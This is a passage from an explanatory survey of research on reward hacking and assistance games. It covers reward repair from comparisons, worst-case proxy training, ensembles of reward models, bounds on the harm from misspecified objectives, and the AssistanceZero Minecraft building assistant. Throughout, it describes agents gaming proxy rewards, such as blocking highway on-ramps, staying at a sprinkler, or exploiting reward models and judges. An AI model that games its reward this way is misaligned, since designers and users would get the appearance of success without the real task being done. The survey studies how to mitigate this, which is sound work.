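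| Highway traffic | Rewards high average speed, not short journeys | Blocks the on-ramp with self-driving cars so that highway traffic stays fast |
| Watering tomatoes | Counts tomatoes that only look watered | Stays at a sprinkler that makes them look watered |

Each simulation also comes with a reference policy, usually a safe but mediocre one. For the pandemic, it imitates measures that real governments took.

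### Repairing the reward with comparisons

A reward that is nearly right can still produce terrible behaviour. In the tomato world, only the bonus at the sprinkler is wrong. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) therefore keep the designer's proxy and learn a correction to add to it, a method they call preference-based reward repair (PBRR).

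In each round, the system trains an agent on the current corrected reward. A person then compares runs of this agent with runs of the reference policy and says which run in each pair is better. The system fits a new correction to all the answers so far and uses it in the next round.

If the proxy ranks a pair of runs wrongly, PBRR could either raise the reward of the better run or lower that of the worse one. It favours lowering, because it penalises any change to the reward of the run that the person preferred. This suits proxies that give too much reward, which the researchers believe account for most known examples of reward hacking. PBRR also penalises changes to the rewards of pairs that the proxy already ranked correctly.

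Suppose a delivery robot can take four routes, and the reference policy always takes route C:

| Route | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 5 |
| D | 8 | 9 |

The robot first takes route A. The person prefers C, so the system lowers the reward for A below the reward for C. Route D, which is the best route, now has the highest reward. This took one comparison, whereas comparing random pairs of routes would take two on average, or 500 if there were a thousand routes.

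But if route B were really worth 12, the robot would never learn this. It would take D, and the person would prefer D to C. The proxy already ranks D above C, so PBRR would leave it unchanged.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared PBRR with learning a reward from scratch and with other ways of correcting the proxy. In the tomato world, an agent that learned from scratch was still failing after 1,800 comparisons. It had learned to reward every entry into a cell with a tomato, although only the first visit to each tomato counts, so it stayed at one tomato. Another method learned a correction from comparisons between the agent's own runs. These runs all headed for the sprinkler, so the comparisons only taught the agent to value the tomatoes along the way.

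After two rounds, PBRR performed much better than every alternative in three of the simulations and about as well as learning from scratch in traffic. It eventually outperformed the reference policy in all four. Using a randomly initialised reference policy made little difference, but PBRR failed in the tomato world when the proxy was replaced with a random reward. The method therefore depends on the information in the designer's reward, even though that reward leads to bad behaviour.

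A computer made all the comparisons, using the true reward plus some random error. Each round took 361 comparisons for traffic and tomatoes, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic. The last figure comes from pairing each of 79 runs of the agent with each of 79 runs of the reference policy. Few people could judge that many pairs of simulated epidemics. Accuracy also matters, since PBRR did worse in the tomato world when the error increased enough that a comparison once right 90% of the time was right only 75% of the time.

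The repaired reward may also fail if an agent trains on it for longer than the agent did during the repair. In the insulin simulation, training a new agent on it for much longer eventually made the results worse.

The paper proves two kinds of guarantee. The first limits how fast the agent's losses accumulate over the rounds, but it requires extra exploration that the tested version lacks, and it assumes that a run's total reward is a linear function of known features. Under the second, which covers the tested version, the agent does at least as well as the reference policy once a new round no longer changes the agent's policy, provided that the comparisons contain no errors and include every relevant pair of runs. This guarantee is weak if the reference policy is poor, as the route example shows.

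PBRR uses people's comparisons to learn what they want, without taking into account why the designer chose the proxy. Inverse reward design assumes that the proxy worked well in the training environment, whereas PBRR is meant for proxies that fail there. PBRR also produces a single corrected reward, not a distribution over possible ones, so the finished agent has no value uncertainty to make it cautious or willing to defer.

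### Training for the worst correlated reward

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r in the situations the reference policy encounters, where 1 means they rise and fall together exactly and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Without asking people for further feedback, they train the agent against the worst-case reward among those with this correlation to the proxy.

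To see what the worst reward looks like, rescale both rewards so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The true reward then has two parts:

true reward = r · proxy + √(1 − r²) · error

The error also has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and it is uncorrelated with the proxy. Otherwise it can take any form, so an imaginary adversary chooses the one that hurts the agent most. The agent's average true reward is then

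r · m − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − m²)

where m is the agent's average proxy reward and χ² measures how much the situations it visits differ from those the reference policy visits.

Suppose m = 1 and χ² = 2. If r is 0.9, the worst case is 0.9 − 0.44 = 0.46, so the agent is certain to improve on the reference policy, which scores 0 on this scale. If r is 0.3, the worst case is 0.3 − 0.95 = −0.65, so the same behaviour might be worse than the reference policy. The paper proves that the formula is a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, as long as the assumed correlation is right and the agent stays within situations that the reference policy visits.

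Outside those situations, the correlation places no limit on the error, so the worst-case reward can be arbitrarily bad. The agent should therefore avoid situations the reference policy never encountered, much as the robot in Lavaland avoids lava, which was missing from its designer's training maps. The method guards against errors in the proxy without inferring what the designer wanted, but it requires someone to supply r.

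The main comparison is with occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), an earlier method that maximises the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy. These are the average true rewards, where higher is better:

| Simulation | Reference policy | ORPO | Worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
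| Tomatoes | 6.0 | 9.1 | 8.2 |

In the pandemic simulation, ORPO did worse than the reference policy, while worst-case training did better. Both methods use a neural network to estimate how far the agent has moved from the reference policy, and most of the difference arose because Liu and colleagues trained theirs more thoroughly. When they gave ORPO the same extra training, it scored −11.1.

Worst-case training has a much larger advantage on the worst-case reward. In traffic, it scored −268 on the rescaled measure, compared with about −19,600 for ORPO. This is as expected, since the method maximises that reward. How much this advantage matters depends on how likely the true reward is to resemble the worst case. In traffic, ORPO did better under the reward that the benchmark treats as true.

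The results are also sensitive to r. In the tomato world, the agent earned true rewards between 6.7 and 8.2 with values from 0.2 to 0.6. With 0.1, or with 0.7 and above, it scored about 1 or less, far below the reference policy. In traffic, the agent's true reward fell from well above the reference policy's to slightly below it when r rose from 0.4 to 0.5. The researchers suggest starting with a moderate value when r is unknown, but a designer who can't measure the true reward may not notice a bad choice.

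A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the adversary can choose only the weights. This variant achieved the highest true reward in the pandemic simulation, −9.9. A designer can also use the adversary's weights to see where the proxy is vulnerable. For the agent trained against the worst case in the traffic simulation, the adversary put nearly all the weight on the gap between cars, which had only a tenth as much weight as speed in the proxy.

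### Discounting disputed rewards

If a designer doesn't know how good the proxy is overall, disagreement between different estimates might at least show where it is unreliable. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, uses two kinds of disagreement. The agent keeps five separate estimates of the value of each action, and three simulated human raters score the actions. The agent then chooses the action with the highest value of

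J = μ / (1 + λ(α · σₘ + β · σₕ))

Here μ is the average of the five estimates, σₘ is their standard deviation, and σₕ is the standard deviation of the raters' scores. The constants λ, α and β determine how much disagreement counts. If all three are 1, a trap with an average value of 20 and standard deviations that add up to 4 scores 20/(1 + 4) = 4. A goal with an average value of 8 and standard deviations that add up to 0.25 scores 8/(1 + 0.25) = 6.4, so the agent chooses the goal.

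The method works only if errors in the reward show up as disagreement, an assumption that Singha states. If all the estimates and all the raters overvalue the trap equally, its score remains 20. The formula can also favor a worse action when values are negative. An action worth −10 with standard deviations of 4 scores −2, so the agent would choose it over one that is certainly worth −3.

A theorem in the paper shows that learning converges if each immediate reward is multiplied by a fixed discount. In the method, the discount changes as the estimates change and applies to the whole estimated value of an action, so the theorem doesn't establish that the method converges.

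In the main test, the agent moved around a 10 × 10 grid with three traps that gave misleading rewards. Over the last 100 episodes, an ordinary agent visited the traps about 4,290 times and the discounting agent 274 times, a reduction of 93.6%. Three conservative learning methods did no better than the ordinary agent. In another comparison on a grid of the same size, the ordinary agent made 141 visits and the discounting agent 10, a similar percentage reduction.

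The discounting agent's average reward was 1.23, compared with 166 for the ordinary agent. Singha explains that the lower reward is intentional, because the agent gives up the points from the traps. But reaching the goal is worth 10 points, so an average of 1.23 suggests that the agent often failed to reach it. As in Lavaland, counting only the visits to bad places can make an agent that accomplishes little look successful.

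This method uses disagreement only as a reason to trust a reward less, so it doesn't infer what people intended either.

### Reward models for language models

In RLHF, the proxy is a reward model, a neural network that predicts which answers people prefer. A language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so developers commonly penalise it for moving too far from the model they started with. They can also train several reward models, as a crude substitute for a posterior over rewards, and combine their scores, for example by using the lowest.

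Liu and colleagues included an ensemble in their language-model test. The proxy was a small reward model with 70 million parameters, and a model with 8 billion parameters stood in for the true reward:

| Method | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −0.29 | 15.97 |
| Ensemble | −0.17 | 16.12 |
| Worst-case training | −0.21 | 16.32 |
| ORPO | −0.23 | 16.51 |

The ensemble achieved the highest proxy reward but the smallest improvement in true reward, so proxy reward was a poor guide to which method helped most. The improvements were all modest, and the "true" reward was itself a learned model, so the test doesn't show which answers people would have preferred.

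Ensembles fail when their members make the same mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the reward models sometimes had similar errors. Ensembles worked better when their members differed from the first stage of training onward, not just in the final stage. If five reward models each independently overrated a bad answer 10% of the time, all five would overrate it only once in 100,000 cases. But if they all learned from raters who preferred confident answers, they might all overrate a confident falsehood. Taking the lowest score would not help then, and their agreement would make the score look reliable.

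A proper posterior over rewards remains difficult to compute for large systems. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) made progress by learning a distribution over the values of actions and deriving the distribution over rewards from it. The usual calculation finds the best behaviour for each possible reward, which requires planning, but calculating the reward from the values of actions is easy. If an action is worth 10 in total, the best next action is worth 8 and the discount factor is 0.9, the immediate reward must be 10 − 0.9 × 8 = 2.8.

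Unlike the three methods for correcting a proxy, Bajgar and colleagues' method infers what a person wants from demonstrations, not from a written reward, and tracks how uncertain the inference is. It is the first Bayesian form of inverse reinforcement learning to learn from raw pixels, which they demonstrated on Atari games. Those games are far simpler than the tasks language models perform.

### The cost of taking a proxy literally

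These simulations show that optimising a reward literally can do harm, but not how much harm to expect from a more capable agent. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell addressed this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) with a model in which a person cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each. Limited resources force trade-offs between the features, and the agent's reward leaves out at least one of them. The agent keeps shifting resources away from the omitted features as long as this increases its reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which the person's utility then falls without limit.

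Suppose a railway has 10 units of money to divide between speed and safety. The passengers' utility is ln(speed) + ln(safety), but the agent's reward includes only speed:

| Speed | Safety | Passengers' utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

The passengers benefit at first, then lose more and more as safety approaches zero. The loss is unlimited only because no amount of speed can make up for having no safety. If their utility were √speed + √safety, it would start at 4.24 and end at 3.16. The theorem depends on how the omitted feature contributes to utility, as well as on the omission itself. The pandemic reward also omits a feature, political cost, but the simulation doesn't establish that the resulting losses could be unlimited.

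*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* instead examines how much information a designer would have to provide to make a very capable agent safe. The agent knows its environment and maximises a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes. The paper calls the agent's performance catastrophic if the expected true reward is below a threshold V, which lies between two benchmarks. The upper benchmark is the best expected result of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or people's wishes. For example, an untrained robot would probably fall over. The lower benchmark is based on what happens when a capable agent maximises an arbitrary reward, possibly rearranging the world to do so.

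The paper's first theorem states that to stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

(1/p) · [V · log₂(V/ε) + (1 − V) · log₂((1 − V)/(1 − ε))]

bits of information about the true reward. Here ε is a value slightly above the average result of maximising the best arbitrary reward. For each outcome, take the chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over environments; p is the highest such chance. The expression in brackets reflects how hard it is to identify a safe outcome. Dividing by p accounts for the fact that any particular safe outcome is unlikely to be attainable, so the designer has to identify many alternatives.

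If V = 0.5, ε = 0.001 and p is one in a billion, the proxy needs about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That much data is easy to store but would be hard to collect from people, because one choice between two runs conveys at most one bit. PBRR's 6,241 comparisons would therefore supply at most 6,241 bits. According to the paper, the real requirement is likely to be far larger. For a coding agent that manages a power grid, the paper suggests that specifying one outcome could take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes.

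These figures depend on the assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Learning that one blackout was bad would then reveal nothing about any other. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by allowing groups of outcomes with the same reward, and p becomes the chance of reaching a given group. The paper argues that this may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. That is plausible for narrow groups, but a capable agent could nearly always reach some outcome in a group as broad as "the grid stays on and nobody is hurt", which would make the bound much smaller. The paper says its results apply to any objective that current industrial methods produce, but this depends on how well those objectives generalise.

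A third theorem concerns agents that optimise less strongly. It shows that even a proxy with very little information can improve on the upper benchmark if the agent stays close enough to policies that were harmless to begin with, and if some of those policies turn out better than others. The railway example has the same pattern, since the passengers do best when the agent stops at an even split. This supports limiting how far a language model moves from its starting point, but the theorem doesn't determine where the limit should be.

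The harm results in both papers apply to an agent whose reward never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that a person can do better by updating the proxy as the agent works, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* suggests learning preferences while the agent operates as a possible remedy. Assistance games build this learning into the agent's task.

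## Solving assistance games at scale: a Minecraft building assistant

Assistance games are hard to solve because the assistant has to consider every goal the human might have, and how each of its own moves would affect what she does next. In the smallest version of the game, the human makes one move and the assistant responds. A policy for the human assigns an action to each of her possible preferences, and a policy for the assistant assigns a response to each of her actions. With ten preferences and five actions for each player, even this version has about 30 billion pairs of policies to search.

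Lazarski and Fisac's one-round method avoids this search. Its running time grows only in proportion to the number of goals and of each player's actions, but the method works only when every goal has its own signal.

The assistant also needs a model of the human user. If that model is unrealistic, even an assistant that plans perfectly with it may be useless to a real person. Two Berkeley projects, both co-authored by Russell, address these difficulties. One proves guarantees for a simple repeated game, and the other trains an assistant for a far larger game and tests it with people.

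### A guarantee of 63%

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a game that lasts T rounds. In each round the human has a preference that the assistant can't see. She acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1.

They measure success by regret, the amount by which the players' total reward falls short of a benchmark. The benchmark is a fraction α of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, chosen in hindsight when all the preferences are known:

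regret = α · (total reward of the best pair) − (total reward earned)

Suppose the best pair would have earned 900 points in 1,000 rounds and the players earned 500. If α is 1, their regret is 400. If α is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, the benchmark is 569 points and their regret is 69.

If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms that achieve this for α = 1 − 1/e. Regret grows as T^(3/4), or as √T if the players agree on a code beforehand. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the average shortfall after a million rounds would be about 0.03 without the code and 0.001 with it.

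The algorithms are efficient because they treat the assistant's policy as a menu. Each item pairs a human action with the response it triggers, and the human picks the one she prefers. Adding an item never makes her worse off, but it helps less when the menu is already good. Adding tea to a menu that offers only coffee helps everyone who prefers tea, while a fourth kind of tea would help few people. This property, called submodularity, allows known methods to find good menus without checking every one.

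Those methods can't guarantee more than 63% of the best result, because the assistant's task can include a problem called maximum coverage. For example, the human may have k buttons, each of which the assistant can link to any of a long list of responses. Each response satisfies some preferences and not others, and the assistant must choose the k responses that together satisfy the most preferences.

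The obvious approach is to pick the response that satisfies the most preferences, then the one that satisfies the most additional preferences, and so on. Each pick closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best total possible with k responses, so after k picks the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of that total. For large k this is about 1/e, or 37%, so the picks achieve at least about 63% of the best possible total. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing a larger fraction is NP-hard.

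Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use this result to show that no efficient learning algorithm for assistance games can beat 1 − 1/e unless RP = NP. Few computer scientists believe that RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. The limit concerns the hardest games, so an algorithm may still do much better in a particular game.

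### What the human has to do

The two players also have to learn separately. In each round, the human's algorithm uses the preferences so far to compute a plan for both players, and the human carries out her half. The assistant doesn't see the plan. It keeps a separate record for each human action and learns by trial and error which response earns the most reward.

The assistant has to adapt each time the human changes her plan, so her algorithm changes plans only about √T times. An assistant that follows m changes loses roughly √(T · m), which is T^(3/4) when m = √T.

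The players can avoid trial and error by using a code. Before the game, they agree on a random string of human actions and a way to encode assistant policies as human actions. When the plan changes, the human plays the string and then encodes the assistant's new policy. If each player has ten actions and the game lasts a million rounds, the string takes 12 actions and the policy takes 10, so the human spends 22 rounds on each change acting without regard to what she currently wants.

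The theorem assumes a human who knows the reward for every combination of actions, computes a joint plan and follows the algorithm exactly, which no real person does. It also assumes that the assistant sees the reward after every round, which the original assistance game does not allow.

Her preferences may differ from round to round, but the whole sequence must be fixed before play begins. If an opponent could choose each preference after seeing the earlier rounds, any pair of learners would fall at least T/6 short of the best pair in some games with three preferences and two human actions. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a person whose preferences change in response to the assistant's actions.

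The regret bound also grows with the number of actions. If each player has ten actions, the main term of the T^(3/4) bound has a factor of 100. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is then uninformative until after 100 million rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues think the bound may grow faster with the number of actions than necessary. They leave open what happens when a person keeps one goal throughout a long interaction, as is usual when someone asks for help with a project.

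### A house that only one player can see

In *AssistanceZero*, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues studied a long interaction of this kind but did not seek a guarantee. They fixed a model of the human and trained an assistant to respond to it as well as possible, which reduces the problem to a POMDP with a single decision-maker.

Their game takes place in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each empty or holding one of nine types of block. The players can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, which gives each over 20,000 possible actions, although most are invalid at any moment. Only the human sees the plan of the house. Both players gain a point for each correct placement or removal by either of them, and lose a point for each incorrect one.

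The houses come from a collection that people built when asked to make any house they liked. There are more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. But houses have a lot in common, so the assistant can guess much of a plan from a few human moves. It needs to know little about the plan for some jobs, such as digging out the foundation, but a lot to add the final decorations.

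Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. An assistant trained with PPO easily learned to build a house it could see, but it learned to do almost nothing when the house was hidden.

The researchers blame noisy rewards. The shared reward depends on the human's moves as well as the assistant's, and even a sensible guess sometimes loses a point. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses are wrong, so it mainly learns that building loses points and stops building before it has learned enough about houses to guess well.

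The researchers then tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, with extra encouragement to choose the right type. This helped slightly, but it meant the assistant and the human no longer shared the same reward. They warn that such an assistant could earn more by preventing the human from placing blocks and placing them itself.

### Planning with a guessed goal

The paper's algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level through self-play. AlphaZero looks ahead by simulating sequences of moves, which requires knowing what position each move leads to and who wins at the end. In the building game, the next state and the reward are both unknown to the assistant, because the next state depends on the human's move and the reward depends on the hidden plan.

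AssistanceZero therefore learns to predict both. A neural network takes in everything that has happened so far and has four outputs, called heads:

- The policy head suggests actions for the assistant.
- The value head estimates the total future reward.
- The goal head gives the probability of each block type in each cell of the finished house.
- The human-action head predicts the human's next move.

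In each simulated step, the search picks the assistant action a with the highest value of

Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a))

Here h is the history so far, Q is the average result of trying action a in earlier simulations, and π is the probability the policy head gives a. N(h, a) is the number of times the search has tried a at h, N(h) is the total number of tries at h, and c sets how much the search explores. The second term favours actions with a high π that the search has rarely tried.

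The search then draws a human action from the fourth head and uses the goal head to estimate the reward. If a cell has a 70% chance of being wood in the finished house and a 30% chance of being empty, placing wood there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. The network updates its prediction of the finished house after each simulated human move, so the search can account for what the assistant would learn by watching her. When the search reaches a new history, the value head estimates the remaining reward.

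During training, the assistant plays thousands of games with the simulated human. The policy head learns to copy the search's choices, and the value head learns to predict the reward that followed. The goal head learns to predict the true plan, and the fourth head learns to predict the human's moves. The goal head thus provides an approximate posterior without applying Bayes' rule to 10^400 possible houses.

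On 1,000 games with houses that the assistants had not seen in training, the results were:

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well at test time without the search, using only its policy head. The search was therefore useful for training the policy, and the advantage over PPO does not come from extra computation during play. Training PPO to also predict the house did not help, which suggests that the assistant has to plan with its predictions to benefit from them. The assistant also needed memory. With memory removed from the network, it got about as many blocks wrong as right.

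### Choosing a simulated human

These results came from experiments with one simulated human, and an assistant could learn to exploit its habits without helping real people. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compared eight human models. They recorded five people building houses over 18 episodes. In half the episodes the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the plan.

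Two of the models trained without these recordings and learned to build houses for maximum reward. One used AlphaZero, and the other used PPO with a bonus for varying its actions, which approximates Boltzmann rationality. Three models learned to imitate the recorded players, one from the solo episodes, one from the assisted episodes and one from both. The last three used piKL, which starts from an imitation model and searches for actions that are human-like and earn high reward.

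The table shows how well four of the models predicted the moves of people building alone, and how quickly each model built houses by itself. Cross-entropy measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Human model | Cross-entropy | Completed after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation, all episodes | 1.89 | 17% | 41% |
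| piKL, all episodes | 1.98 | 44% | 75% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% |

A cross-entropy of 1.89 means the model typically gave a 15% probability to the move the person made. For the PPO model, the typical probability was about 1 in 200,000. The imitation model predicted individual moves best but built too slowly because its small errors accumulated. The piKL model predicted nearly as well and worked at about the speed of a person, partly because the researchers tuned it to match that speed.

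They then trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all eight models. The assistants trained with piKL models did best overall, and those trained with the two reward-maximising models did worst. This counts against Boltzmann rationality as a model of people in long tasks with thousands of possible moves. It may fit people better when they make a simple choice between two options, as in the off-switch game.

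People also departed from the formal definition of the game, in which the human's action depends only on the current state and her goal. An imitation model with memory of earlier moves predicted people's actions better than one without. Memory may help a model infer how skilled a player is and what the player is in the middle of doing.

### Comparison with autocomplete and imitation

The researchers next compared their assistant with two others that they trained in the way companies train language models. The pretrained assistant learned to predict the next human move from 10,000 simulated episodes with the plan removed. It acts when it is confident about what the human would do, much as GitHub Copilot completes code. The fine-tuned assistant started from the pretrained one and learned to imitate the experienced player who had helped in the recordings. All three worked with the piKL human:

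| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings for the fine-tuned assistant, but it had only nine episodes of expert help to imitate. AssistanceZero practised for about 8 million steps with a simulated human and received a score based on the true plan. The result shows the value of practice, but a company with thousands of recordings of expert help might find a smaller gap between the two assistants.

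Fine-tuning of this kind is only the first stage of RLHF, and the researchers did not test the later stages. They argue that when developers apply RLHF to language models, raters compare single responses, and that single moves in Minecraft are hard to judge. More than half of the assistant's moves are steps in some direction, and nobody can say whether stepping left is more helpful than stepping up. But raters could compare longer stretches of play, so it remains unclear how well RLHF would work.

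### Building with real people

Sixteen people then built houses in Minecraft itself. Each built the same house once for practice and then four more times, in an order that varied between participants: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. They did not know which assistant was which. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the fine-tuned assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

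Participants were particularly impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high. When the human broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant worked out the correct height and broke the rest itself. Nobody had programmed this behaviour, which comes from treating the human's actions as evidence about the plan.

This is good evidence that an assistant trained with a simulated human can help real ones, even when the simulation is based on recordings of only five people. But all the participants were copying a plan shown as transparent blocks in the game. They didn't change their minds partway through or want something they couldn't have specified in advance.

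The prior was also unusually good because the training and test houses came from the same collection. The assistant never had to help someone who wanted a different kind of structure, such as a bridge. During training, the program had the exact plan and could score every block against it. An assistant that had to learn about people's values in general would have no such record of the right answers.

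### From houses to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues outline how developers could train language models in the same way. The user's and the assistant's messages would be the actions, and the conversation so far would be the state. Developers would collect descriptions of many tasks people might want done. One language model, perhaps after further training on real conversations, would play a user who wants help with one of these tasks. At the end of the conversation, another would read the task description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests, some of them hidden from the simulated user.

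Since the assistant would be rewarded for the whole conversation, it would have a reason to ask about an unclear task before starting. It would also gain nothing by convincing the simulated user that a broken program worked, because the judge would check the program against the description or the hidden tests.

But the judge's score would still be a proxy. A task description leaves out most of what a user cares about, and tests can miss obvious mistakes, as Abrich showed with duplicate payment requests. The assistant would have less incentive to mislead the user but might learn to exploit the judge. The plan also depends on a language model imitating a user well enough, and the Minecraft experiments showed how much the choice of simulated human matters.

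Language models can also widen the range of goals an assistant considers. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) studies "open-universe assistance games", in which no one lists the possible goals in advance. A language model generates goals that would explain the conversation, removes those that no longer seem relevant and ranks the rest. This partly addresses the problem of a prior that excludes the user's true goal, since the assistant can add new goals when the user says something unexpected. The assistant still can't consider a goal that the language model never generates.

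Other researchers train models to ask better questions without solving a full assistance game. STaR-GATE and ReflectionDPO fine-tune a model to ask questions that lead to better responses later. CollabLLM simulates how a conversation might continue after a reply and rewards the reply accordingly. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) applies CollabLLM's training method to a small language model. Like assistance games, these methods evaluate a message by what happens afterwards.

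### When to ask and when to act

Even an assistant that asks good questions has to decide when to stop asking. *MindZero* (2026) describes the trade-off for a helper in a grid world that watches a person assemble blocks. The helper can't help much if it waits too long to infer the goal, but it may have to undo its work if it commits too early to the wrong one.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) treats this decision as part of an assistance game played in conversation. Its system, REVOIR, needs no training. A language model generates a few things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's likely answers to possible questions, and asks one only if the expected improvement outweighs the user's effort in reading and answering it.

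Suppose someone asks an assistant to book a table at a restaurant with two branches. The assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that she means the one in the centre. The right booking is worth 1 to her, the wrong one is worth 0, and having to answer a question subtracts 0.1. If the first booking is final, booking at once has an expected value of 0.7 and asking first has a value of 0.9, so the assistant should ask.

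Now suppose she can correct a wrong booking, and that doing so also lowers her utility by 0.1. Booking the central branch at once is right 70% of the time, and the other 30% of the time she corrects it and ends up with 0.9. The average is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97, so the assistant should book first. She has to spend time on a correction only when the assistant is wrong, whereas every question takes up her time. This reasoning applies only to mistakes that are easy to undo, so it would usually be better to ask before deleting files.

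The researchers tested REVOIR on ambiguous questions, with a language model playing the users. It gave more accurate answers than ordinary prompting methods. Two versions that asked questions to reduce uncertainty, whether or not the answers would be useful, were about as accurate when the first answer was final. But with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In a test with a smaller model, where users could correct answers, only REVOIR reduced the total number of questions and corrections.

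Giving GPT-5.4-mini more time to reason did not have the same effect. Beyond a low level of reasoning effort, it asked for very few clarifications, and its accuracy didn't consistently improve. It apparently used the extra reasoning to answer its own interpretation of the question.

In a second test, an assistant cooked meals for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. Given examples of some users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 59% of those users' preferences and 56% of the preferences of users it had no examples of. An assistant fine-tuned with ReflectionDPO satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Asking more questions did not make up for using the answers less well, since even an assistant that always asked did about six percentage points worse than REVOIR.

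REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it would undervalue asking whether a present is for a child if the answer were useful only for choosing the next question. The results also depend on simulated users. Human annotators' judgments about whether to accept an answer matched the simulator's in 72 of 89 cases, which supports using the simulator for this test but doesn't show how real users would react to being questioned.

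People find the assistant's job hard too. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026), 50 people questioned a simulated shopper for up to 15 turns, then ranked 15 products by how well they matched what the shopper wanted. Their first choice was right 48% of the time overall, but only 18% of the time for a travel mug. A random guess would be right about 7% of the time. An assistant can therefore be quite uncertain about a simple purchase even after a long conversation.

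### Helping without guessing the goal

Some of the same researchers at Berkeley have also tried to avoid inferring goals altogether. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) train a coding assistant to increase its user's empowerment, a measure of how much the user's actions influence what happens next. A programmer has little influence of this kind when she types predictable code, so the assistant should write the routine parts and stop when she has a real decision to make.

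Their method, Empower, needs only examples of code and a language model that estimates how predictable each continuation is. From a random point in a program, it finds the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold, and trains the assistant to suggest exactly that much. Suppose the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 90%, 95%, 90% and 30%, each given the ones before. The first three have a combined probability of 77%, and all four have 23%. With a threshold of 50%, the assistant learns to suggest three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

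Eighteen people tried the Empower assistant and an ordinary model whose suggestions the researchers had limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text). They did not know which was which, and 78% said they would rather use Empower. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the other assistant, and its suggestions were about half as long. Participants accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions and 6.2% of the other assistant's, and they later deleted less of what they had accepted from Empower.

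Programmers usually rejected both assistants' suggestions, and all the tasks were competition problems, which differ from everyday programming. The study didn't include an assistant that inferred the programmer's goal, so it doesn't show that ignoring goals works better than inferring them. It shows that people value an assistant that stops at the right point.

Empower needs neither a prior over rewards nor a model of how people pursue them. But Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment is a proxy for what the user wants. Code can be predictable and still contain a bug, and a programmer stuck on a hard decision may want help with the part that Empower leaves to her. An assistant that inferred her goal could help there, but it might get the goal wrong.

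## Whether human values can be inferred, and what "provably" covers

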